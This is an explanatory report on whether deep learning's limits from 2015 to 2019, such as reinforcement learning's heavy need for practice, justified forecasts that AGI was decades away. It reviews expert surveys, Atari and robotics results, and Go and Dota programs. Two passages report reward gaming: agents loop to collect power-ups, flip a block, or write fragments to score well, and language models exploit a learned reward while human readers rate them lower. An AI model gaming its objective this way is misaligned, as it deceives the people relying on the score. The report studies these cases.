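# Did deep learning's limits in 2015–2019 justify long AGI timelines?

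## The question and what researchers forecast in 2016

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Between 2015 and 2019, most people who forecast its arrival put it decades away. In those years researchers also documented serious weaknesses in deep learning, the technique behind most of the field's headline results. Game-playing programs needed far more practice than a person does, and image classifiers changed their answers when someone altered a picture too slightly for the eye to notice. This report asks whether the evidence of such weaknesses gave forecasters good reason to expect a long wait. Later progress does not settle the question, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong, and a forecast can also be right by luck.

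### Deep learning in brief

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable "weight", adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. Deep learning means training a network with many layers. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. A training algorithm measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After a very large number of these small adjustments, the network may do something useful. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, and it is often impossible to read them off the weights.

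In supervised learning, each training example is labeled with the answer the network should give. The network receives a photograph and outputs "dog", and the algorithm compares that output with the label a person assigned. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses rewards instead of labeled answers. The system acts, say by moving a joystick, and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The reward may come long after the action that earned it, which is one reason RL systems tend to need so many attempts.

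Neural networks go back to the 1950s, and for much of their history most AI researchers thought other approaches more promising. The result of the 2012 ImageNet contest did more than any other to change that. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older methods. Within a few years deep learning had become the dominant method in computer vision and speech recognition, and was spreading to translation.

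The Toronto method was mostly old, but it used far more labelled data and ran on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical to train. An observer could conclude that still more data and computing power would make the method much more capable. They could just as easily conclude that the field had found the kind of problem that suited an old idea (fixed categories, a million examples, a clear right answer) and that most of what people do is nothing like it.

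### What "long timelines" can mean

A person's AGI timeline is how likely they think it is that AGI will exist by each future year. People usually quote only the median, the year when that probability reaches 50%. In this report, someone has long timelines if their median is 30 or more years away.

The median leaves out a good deal. Take two imaginary forecasters at the end of 2018, Anna and Carl, who both name 2058 as their median:

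| Chance of AGI by | 2028 | 2038 | 2058 | 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Carl | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Anna thinks she knows roughly what is missing and how long such advances take. Carl has no idea whether the field is one insight away or fifty, so he spreads his probability more widely over earlier and later dates. Their median dates are the same, but Carl thinks AGI within ten years is fifteen times as likely as Anna does. For anyone deciding in 2018 whether to prepare for AGI, the probability that it arrives by 2028 matters more than the median.

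A late median forecast for AGI is a different claim from a very low probability of AGI within about 10 to 15 years. People also used "long timelines" to mean that existing methods could not reach AGI at any scale, which is a claim without a date. Someone who believed this might still expect AGI soon because they expected new methods soon, while someone who thought existing methods were sufficient in principle might believe that enough computing power was forty years away.

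The documented weaknesses bear most directly on that claim about methods. A 2017 network's failure at some task is evidence about 2017 networks. Forecasting a date from that failure requires at least judging whether larger or differently trained networks would fail too, and how long a replacement would take to find. A weakness might well justify a late median but do little to justify Anna's 1%.

### The 2016 survey

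The most widely discussed record of what researchers believed is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than AGI as defined above because it includes physical work and cost.

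Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the chance that it would exist within a given number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years (2025) and 50% after 45 years (2061).

The 10% figure is an average, so a confident minority can pull it up. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%, though none of them gave that answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the survey's fuller results, including medians. The median answer was 1% when respondents were asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, and 15 years when they were asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 10%. The typical machine-learning researcher of 2016 was therefore closer to Anna than the 10% figure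 suggests, and a minority was well beyond Carl.

Rewording the question moved the answers much further. Some respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then said when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For this "full automation of labour" the averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% only after 122. These are the medians that AI Impacts reported:

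| Question | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 15 | 40 | 1% | 10% |
| The job of AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 0% | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 | 90 | 0% | 0.01% |

The rows are inconsistent with each other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, including AI research, so HLMI cannot come before full automation. Yet respondents as a group forecast HLMI fifty years before full automation. The twenty-year forecasts under the two wordings differ by a factor of a thousand. Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. People asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%.

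It is unclear why the occupations wording had this effect. Thinking about actual jobs may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not, or respondents may have read "every task" loosely. Either way, it seems unlikely that most of them already had a settled date in mind. They seem to have formed one when asked, based on what the question suggested. A third of those asked said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the arrival of HLMI.

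Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. The averaged forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, and within 74 years among those who took it in North America. Many of the Asian group were by then studying or working outside Asia, and both groups published at the same conferences, so they had much the same evidence about deep learning. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers. For truck driving, a concrete task expected fairly soon, both groups forecast a little over ten years, and they differed by less than half a year. The 44-year gap on HLMI has to come largely from something other than the technical record, perhaps general attitudes to technology, though the survey does not show what it was. Respondents did not know how far apart they were, and more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed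 "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

Under every wording of the question, the median respondent put the 50% date at least 40 years away, so long timelines, in the sense of a late median, were the normal view in the field. The exact date was unreliable. The near-term probability was even less reliable, ranging from 10% down to zero depending on who averaged the answers and how they worded the question.

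Grace and colleagues themselves discussed how reliable such forecasts are. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. As grounds for more confidence, they noted that long-run progress in many technologies has been regular and that pooling many guesses improves accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, adds that experts have no track record at predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well their stated probabilities match events, however a survey is designed.

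Other answers in the survey suggest some of the reasoning behind the dates. One question asked what outsiders who worried about AI risk most often misunderstood. Of the 74 respondents who described a misunderstanding, 13 said that outsiders underestimated the distance to AGI at the current rate of progress, and only 2 said that people overestimated the distance to strong AI. Yet 67% of respondents asked about the pace of progress thought it had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first (the median career was six years long). The questionnaire itself mentioned some of deep learning's weaknesses. For example, an item on recognising a new kind of object from a single picture included a note that deep networks "often need hundreds of examples".

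### Other surveys, before and since

Surveys from around the same time gave similar dates. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, polled 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in January and February 2017. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI group, 2065 for the roboticists, and 2039 for readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, most of them presumably not experts. Walsh asked when a computer could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier than the 2016 survey's standard of doing everything better than everyone for less money. The experts' dates should therefore have been earlier than those in the 2016 survey, but they were not, probably because both groups were answering a vaguer question about when AI becomes "human-level".

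Forecasts also depend on who is asked. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 and 2013, had a median of 2040 for the same low bar, but 72 of its 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and they gave earlier dates than the rest. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 80 Fellows of the main American AI association when "superintelligence" would arrive. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Walsh noted that options this coarse make comparison difficult. They also gave respondents no way to express a small probability, such as a 5% chance within ten years.

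*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) avoided broad terms for advanced AI and asked what share of the tasks people do for pay AI could do. The survey was conducted at three conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 attendees completed it. The median answer was 21.5% already, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI systems could together do 90% of such tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. For a single broadly capable system, the median dates were 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. By the 30-year standard, whether these respondents held long timelines therefore depended on whether the question specified 90% or 99% of tasks, and whether one system had to do them all. The dates for a 10% chance differed proportionally more, from 10 years for many systems to reach 90% to 30 years for one system to reach 99%.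 As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, attendees of the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates.

Expert forecasts made in 2026 give earlier dates but still vary widely. In April and May, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists for non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

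### The cut-off

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The usual protection against this hindsight bias is to fix a date and judge forecasters only by what they could have known by then. This report uses 31 December 2018, so a result counts for or against the long forecasts only if an observer could have read it by that date. The report labels evidence from 2019 separately, including a repeat of the researcher survey. Later evidence can show what became of a weakness in deep learning, but not what someone should have believed about it in 2018. Researchers answered the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in the summer of 2018, so it shows what they thought then, but the results came out in January 2019, too late for the observer to use.

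## Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots

At the end of 2018, one of deep learning's most easily quantified weaknesses was the amount of practice that deep reinforcement learning needed. Researchers mostly measured this on simulated robots and on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. Both were cheap and fast to run, and an Atari game's score provided a ready-made reward.

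### How a deep Q-network learns a game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London AI company DeepMind, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the program that started this line of work.

DQN receives only the screen and the score. Its network takes in four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each possible joystick action. This number, the action's Q-value, estimates how much reward the program will collect from now on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. To play, the program picks the action with the highest Q-value.

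At first these estimates are worthless. Training improves them by making them consistent with the rewards and with each other. The Q-value of an action should equal the reward it earns immediately plus the discounted Q-value of the best action on the next screen. DQN measures the mismatch as

(r + γ · max Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here s is the current screen, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next screen, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1. Q̄ comes from an older copy of the network, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. Training then goes round a loop:

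1. The program picks an action. At first it always picks at random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
2. It stores the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a memory of the latest million such records.
3. It draws 32 records at random from the memory and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the mismatch on them.
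4. It goes back to step 1, for millions of frames.

Drawing old records at random lets the program use each one several times and keeps it from training on many nearly identical screens in a row.

DQN is slow to link a reward to the actions that led to it. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks and scores when the ball hits one, perhaps two seconds after it left the paddle. At first, only the last screen before the hit gains value. Then the screen before that can gain some, and so on back to the moment the ball left the paddle. DQN makes about 15 decisions a second, so this takes about 30 steps.

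The 2013 version of DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) beat earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. A 2015 version reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. DQN used the same design and settings for every game, but each game needed a new network trained from scratch.

### Why it needed so much practice

Much of the difficulty in reinforcement learning comes from the feedback. The reward at each step is a single number, usually zero, and Mnih and colleagues noted that a reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

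The program also has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long sequence of correct moves to collect the first points. Random joystick movements almost never produce that sequence, so DQN gets almost no rewards to learn from. A program that explores too little can also settle on a poor way to earn reward. In one run on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the program learned to slide on its back. It had probably found early on that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a flip earned slightly more, and never tried getting up.

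Finally, the network starts with no knowledge of the world. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) compared DQN with people on Frostbite, a game about building an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DQN trained for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than 10% as high as a professional player who had trained for about two hours. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but still needed hundreds of hours of play. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test on two people, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

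A good part of people's apparent speed at learning video games comes from what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) masked the visual cues that players of a simple game rely on, such as which things look like objects. Players needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the masked version. This result could support either longer or shorter AGI timelines. A machine without such knowledge is very far behind people, but if another kind of training could supply it, the machine would have much less to learn by trial and error.

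### The figures in early 2018

The main case against deep RL came from someone in the field, Irpan (2018), who worked on robotics at Google Brain. His *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* collected failures that researchers knew about but seldom published. He wrote that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

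Irpan took his Atari figures from Rainbow, then the best system. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, had combined six published improvements to DQN. One replays surprising experiences more often, and another counts several steps of reward at once, so the system learns sooner which earlier actions led to a reward. They scored each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%, and took the median over 57 games. Irpan read from their chart that Rainbow passed 100% after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, whereas most people pick up these games in minutes. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million.

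Programs that controlled simulated robots also needed a lot of experience. They took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn standard tasks, even though they received the exact position of every joint and did not have to interpret images. DeepMind's "parkour" project, in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles, used 64 "workers" for over 100 hours. Irpan estimated this at 6,400 CPU hours, assuming that each worker was one processor.

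He conceded that none of this matters in games, where practice is almost unlimited, but said it does matter for a physical robot, which is slow and breaks. When he looked for deep RL in commercial use, he found two projects, both at Google. One reduced power use in data centres, and the other designed neural networks. Older methods often did better even in simulation. Planning software from 2012 controlled similar simulated bodies about as well with no training, and ordinary search beat DQN at Atari. Both had the unfair advantage of trying out moves in the simulator before making them.

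### Unreliable training, wrong rewards and poor transfer

Training was also unreliable. One of the simplest control tasks is balancing a pendulum upright. Irpan ran the same correct program on it ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. Three runs failed, and by the field's standards that counted as working. He wrote that in supervised learning, a failure rate like that would have convinced him his code had a bug.

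In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a large difference by chance. But researchers were in effect making such choices all the time. Some papers reported only their best few runs, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) pointed out that every deep RL paper in the group's review had used five seeds or fewer. The choice of software mattered too. Three published implementations of one algorithm, with the same network, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

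The variation in results between random seeds was another reason for pessimism about deep reinforcement learning as engineering, but it is less clear what it showed about the pace of progress. If five seeds are too few to distinguish a better algorithm from a lucky result, then some of the advances reported in 2016 and 2017 were not real, and some ideas that researchers discarded may have been good.

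Even a program that learns reliably will learn whatever behaviour scores well on its reward function. In a boat-racing game, the reward included points for picking up power-ups along the course, and the program learned to collect them over and over because this scored higher than finishing the race. A robot arm, rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a Lego block, flipped the block upside down instead of lifting it. When the software company Salesforce used RL to maximise a standard automatic score for text summaries, the highest-scoring model wrote broken fragments, and the company chose another model. Irpan thought such cases were rarer than runs that got stuck in a poor strategy, but they showed how exactly a reward had to be specified.

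A network's training in one setting was of little use in another. A DQN trained on one Atari game could not play another well, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes this limit. Skill against one opponent did not carry over to another either. In an experiment with a laser-tag game, pairs of programs trained together learned to hunt each other down. When the researchers matched a player from one pair against a player from another, the two no longer did this, although the pairs differed only in their random seed. Irpan noted that Go programs trained by self-play seemed to be an exception.

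In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018), Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, attributed most of these problems to programs learning from scratch. He compared this to learning your first board game from a friend who tells you the legal moves but not the aim or the scoring. After thousands of losses, you might win a game. Kurenkov argued that no person would learn this way if they could ask questions, and that for most tasks a machine had no reason to either. He proposed giving programs prior experience and instruction.

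### The hopeful half of Irpan's essay

Irpan arranged his essay from pessimism to optimism, and people who cited only the title missed the optimistic part. He saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given time, and described several ways it might. He gave no date for AGI.

One remedy Irpan considered was to use RL "just as the fine-tuning step". The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had learned from records of human games before it began to improve by trial and error, so it didn't have to start from random play. Another was to learn the reward function from people instead of writing it by hand. Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a reward learned from human ratings could be easier to train on than the hand-written original. Irpan also expected that good prior knowledge could greatly reduce learning time, though he thought it would be very hard to design.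 He hoped for an "ImageNet for control", a set of varied tasks that would do for RL what ImageNet had done for vision. He thought a program with a good model of its environment would need less real practice, but that learning such models from images was usually too hard. He doubted that faster hardware would fix everything.

He summarized his mood as "a lot of short-term pessimism, balanced by even more long-term optimism", which seems about right given what was known. A reader in 2018 had strong grounds to doubt that a network starting from nothing would soon learn real-world jobs by trial and error. That reader had much weaker grounds to doubt all the other routes, since the leading critic had named several and could point to working examples of two. But none of those routes had yet worked on a wide range of tasks.

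Published results also showed that the amount of training required was falling fast. DQN had trained on 200 million frames in 2015, and Hessel and colleagues reported in October 2017 that Rainbow matched DQN's best median score after 7 million. It was therefore a mistake to treat the 83 hours as a fixed property of the method.

### Gains in sample efficiency after 2018

Some of deep reinforcement learning's weaknesses stopped mattering because researchers fixed or bypassed them. Fixing a weakness meant getting the same kind of system to do the same task well. Bypassing it meant getting the desired result with a different method, one in which the weakness did little harm.

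Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to compare how many frames successive systems needed to reach a fixed score. On Atari, sample efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. He warned against extrapolating this trend, which on some tasks would soon predict learning from a single step of experience. Progress had also been uneven. As of 2020, the best result on all 57 Atari games dated from 2018.

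Researchers later retuned Rainbow to learn from little data, mainly by training it more often on each frame it had already seen. That alone made it more than ten times as efficient in the low-data range. Few people had tried to reduce the amount of simulated play their systems used, because it was so easy to generate, and they had tuned for the highest final score instead. The 83 hours of play reported for Rainbow in 2018 was therefore partly a result of that choice.

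Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects used even more play, up to 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, but it still needed a huge amount of practice.

The amount of data needed to learn Atari games fell sharply in 2021, on a benchmark that allows 400,000 frames per game, a little under two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) presented EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look several moves ahead before acting. Irpan had thought such models were usually too hard to learn from images. A large part of the gain in data efficiency came from an extra training signal. The program predicts its own internal summary of the next screen, then compares the prediction with the summary it computes when the screen arrives. Every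 frame therefore provides hundreds of numbers as feedback, even when the score does not change.

| System | Year | Play per game | Median score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 924 hours | below human | 57 |
| Distributional DQN | 2017 | 324 hours | human level | 57 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 83 hours | human level | 57 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | under 2 hours | 109% of human | 26 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the two-hour benchmark uses 26 games that do not require advanced exploration or memory. The fair comparison is with DQN on the same 26 games, where it reached a median of 96% with 500 times as much data, according to Ye and colleagues.

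Later systems did more to extend the gain to other methods and tasks than to increase it. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached a human-level average score with two hours of play and no look-ahead, using about six hours on one graphics chip. Their program, BBF, used a larger network, trained on each experience many times, and periodically reset or perturbed some of its weights to limit the influence of early training. The average makes BBF look better than it was, since it beat the human score on only 12 of the 26 games, while EfficientZero did so on 14. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) applied EfficientZero's approach to simulated robots, using 50,000 to 200,000 interactions. It still held the Atari record according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

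In November 2026 the gains were still coming, but they were modest. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five BBF networks and raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is human level, using about eight times as much computation. They ran both systems in a setting that takes less computation than the one in which BBF does best. With this little data, making a single network five times as wide lowered the score to 0.72.

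Opinions differ about whether seed sensitivity is still a problem. Tessler replied to Irpan two years later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, saying that the field had tackled most of the problems Irpan listed and that agents now found good solutions consistently. But in the same post, one algorithm does best with a discount of 0.99 on one simulated robot and needs a different value on another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches students that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Better algorithms have reduced the variance between seeds, and researchers deal with the rest by running more seeds and reporting the spread.

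### Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

The most important use of RL in the following years avoided the problem by starting with a language model already trained to predict the next word on a huge body of text, and applying RL only afterwards. This combines Irpan's fine-tuning step with his learned rewards.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, whose training method became standard for chat assistants. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers written by people. Then they had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained a second network to predict the rankings. They used that network's output as the reward for RL. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not had this training. A year later, Schwarzer and colleagues listed conversational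 agents alongside Go among deep RL's successes.

From 2024, companies also used RL to train models to reason through problems step by step, rewarding answers that a program could check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a stripped-down version of this method in January 2025. It trained its R1-Zero model from a pretrained network, rewarding only correct final answers and proper formatting. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

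Pretraining eases the problems that made DQN need so much practice. One was exploration. A program that picks at random from 50,000 word fragments would produce one particular ten-fragment answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, which makes the search far harder than in Montezuma's Revenge. A pretrained model already writes sensible mathematics and solves some problems, so it earns rewards from the start of RL, and training can make the successful approaches more common. It also largely has the knowledge of the world that DQN lacked, because people wrote that knowledge down. Feedback is still sparse, often one number for a whole page of reasoning, but a model that is nearly right does not need much.

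None of this made learning from scratch efficient. DeepSeek's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Training still required vast amounts of data, but mostly at a stage where the data already existed and cost little to use. This avoided the inefficiency without fixing it, so it remains a problem wherever no such store of data exists.

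Misspecified rewards also affected language models. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries using a reward learned from people. Moderate training improved the summaries, but with too much, the predicted reward kept rising while human readers liked the summaries less, much as in Salesforce's experiment. Learning the reward from people let researchers train models on goals that nobody could write down as a formula, but the learned reward was still an approximation that a model could exploit.

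### How far behind people in 2025 and 2026?

On the two-hour benchmark, agents that start from random weights now roughly match, on average, a human with the same amount of practice, though the games were chosen to exclude some of the hardest. Transfer has improved much less. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues trained agents on Atari games for 200 million frames and then made the games easier. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and made the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball.

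More than 120 people played one game each, first in the original version and then in the altered one. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores mostly fell. Even IMPALA, which held up best, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The agents can learn to rely on cues that the altered games remove. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball, which fails when the paddle stops moving.

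The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers chose games on which most agents were known to have trouble, and people had 15 minutes to adjust to the new version while the agents' weights stayed frozen. IMPALA, which started from a very high level, also stayed above the human benchmark on average across a wider set of variations. Still, stopping the traffic should not make it harder for an agent to cross a road. Lake and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that changing a game's appearance would ruin a trained DQN's performance, and nine years later agents of the same kind had a similar weakness.

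Each of these agents was a network trained from scratch on a single game. The results do not show how well a large pretrained model would learn a game it had never seen, which matters more for AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes a milestone that would test this, which is to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. That is much harder than learning 26 familiar Atari games with two hours of play on each.

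## Victories at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Deep reinforcement learning produced its most famous successes while Irpan and others were recording its failures. Between October 2015 and October 2019, programs trained with it beat professionals at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Many researchers had expected this to take much longer. Anyone who took the technique's need for so much practice as a reason to expect AGI late also had to account for these results.

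### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess programs dealt with a milder version of this problem by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula written by experts, but nobody had written a good formula for Go.

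*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had a policy network that gave each legal move a probability. The network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players on an online server, and predicted the player's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it had won. A separate value network learned from the copy's games to predict who would win from a given position.

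AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position:

1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average result so far of continuations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it.
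2. At the edge of the tree, it evaluates the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game, which a fast and crude policy plays out to the end.
3. It passes this evaluation back up the tree, updating Q and N for every move on the path, and returns to step 1.

The bonus steers the search towards promising moves at first, then shrinks as evidence about them grows. When time for the search runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it explored most often.

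Much of AlphaGo's strength came from search. On a single machine it rated 2,890, while its policy network alone rated 1,517, on a scale where a 230-point gap means the stronger side wins 79% of games. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal games. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

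### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo depended on human games. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented in October 2017, used none. It had one network that output both the move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result, and its weights started out random. The program played itself, running a search before every move, and stored the probabilities π that the search arrived at along with the eventual result z. Training then reduced

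(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's immediate preferences towards those it reached by looking ahead. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets.

This arrangement eased two of the problems that slowed DQN on Atari. Feedback was no longer rare, because every position supplied a training target for all the legal moves. And because the opponent was always about equally good, even a program playing at random won about half its games and could learn from the results.

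After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, played almost as well without looking ahead as the full program that beat Fan Hui had played with search, with Elo ratings of 3,055 and 3,144 respectively.

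Some knowledge of Go remained. The search used the rules as a perfect simulator, the network's layout matched the board, and training treated rotated and mirrored positions as equivalent. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using this symmetry and removed the search settings tuned to Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but still needed a separate network for each game.

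AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) generating games. Chess programmers objected that the first match had handicapped Stockfish, for instance by fixing its thinking time at one minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues answered much of this criticism in *AlphaZero* (December 2018) with a 1,000-game match at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

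### Dota 2 and StarCraft II, without tree search

Go and chess players take turns and see the whole board. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases. Everyone acts at once, and a team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and the program OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per match.

OpenAI Five chose actions directly from a neural network's output, without searching through future positions. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the team's five characters, or "heroes", and received a long list of numbers describing the game rather than the screen image. OpenAI trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. The program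 played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, which discouraged it from settling on a strategy that worked only against its current version.

The developers also helped by writing a reward that gave points for gold, kills and similar signs of progress, and by scripting what the heroes bought. In a simpler one-against-one version, the system also learned from a reward given only for winning, but training took about ten times as long and the system reached only semi-professional level.

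In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that the program was playing 180 years of Dota a day and had begun to beat amateur teams. OpenAI's researchers had thought that planning over such long periods would need new methods, but wrote that scale had been enough, "contrary to our own expectations". On 5 August the program won two games against a team of very strong players, then lost a third in which OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes. Later that month it lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota's main tournament, though OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) judged that it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* described the human teams trapping the bots in situations they had not learned how to escape.

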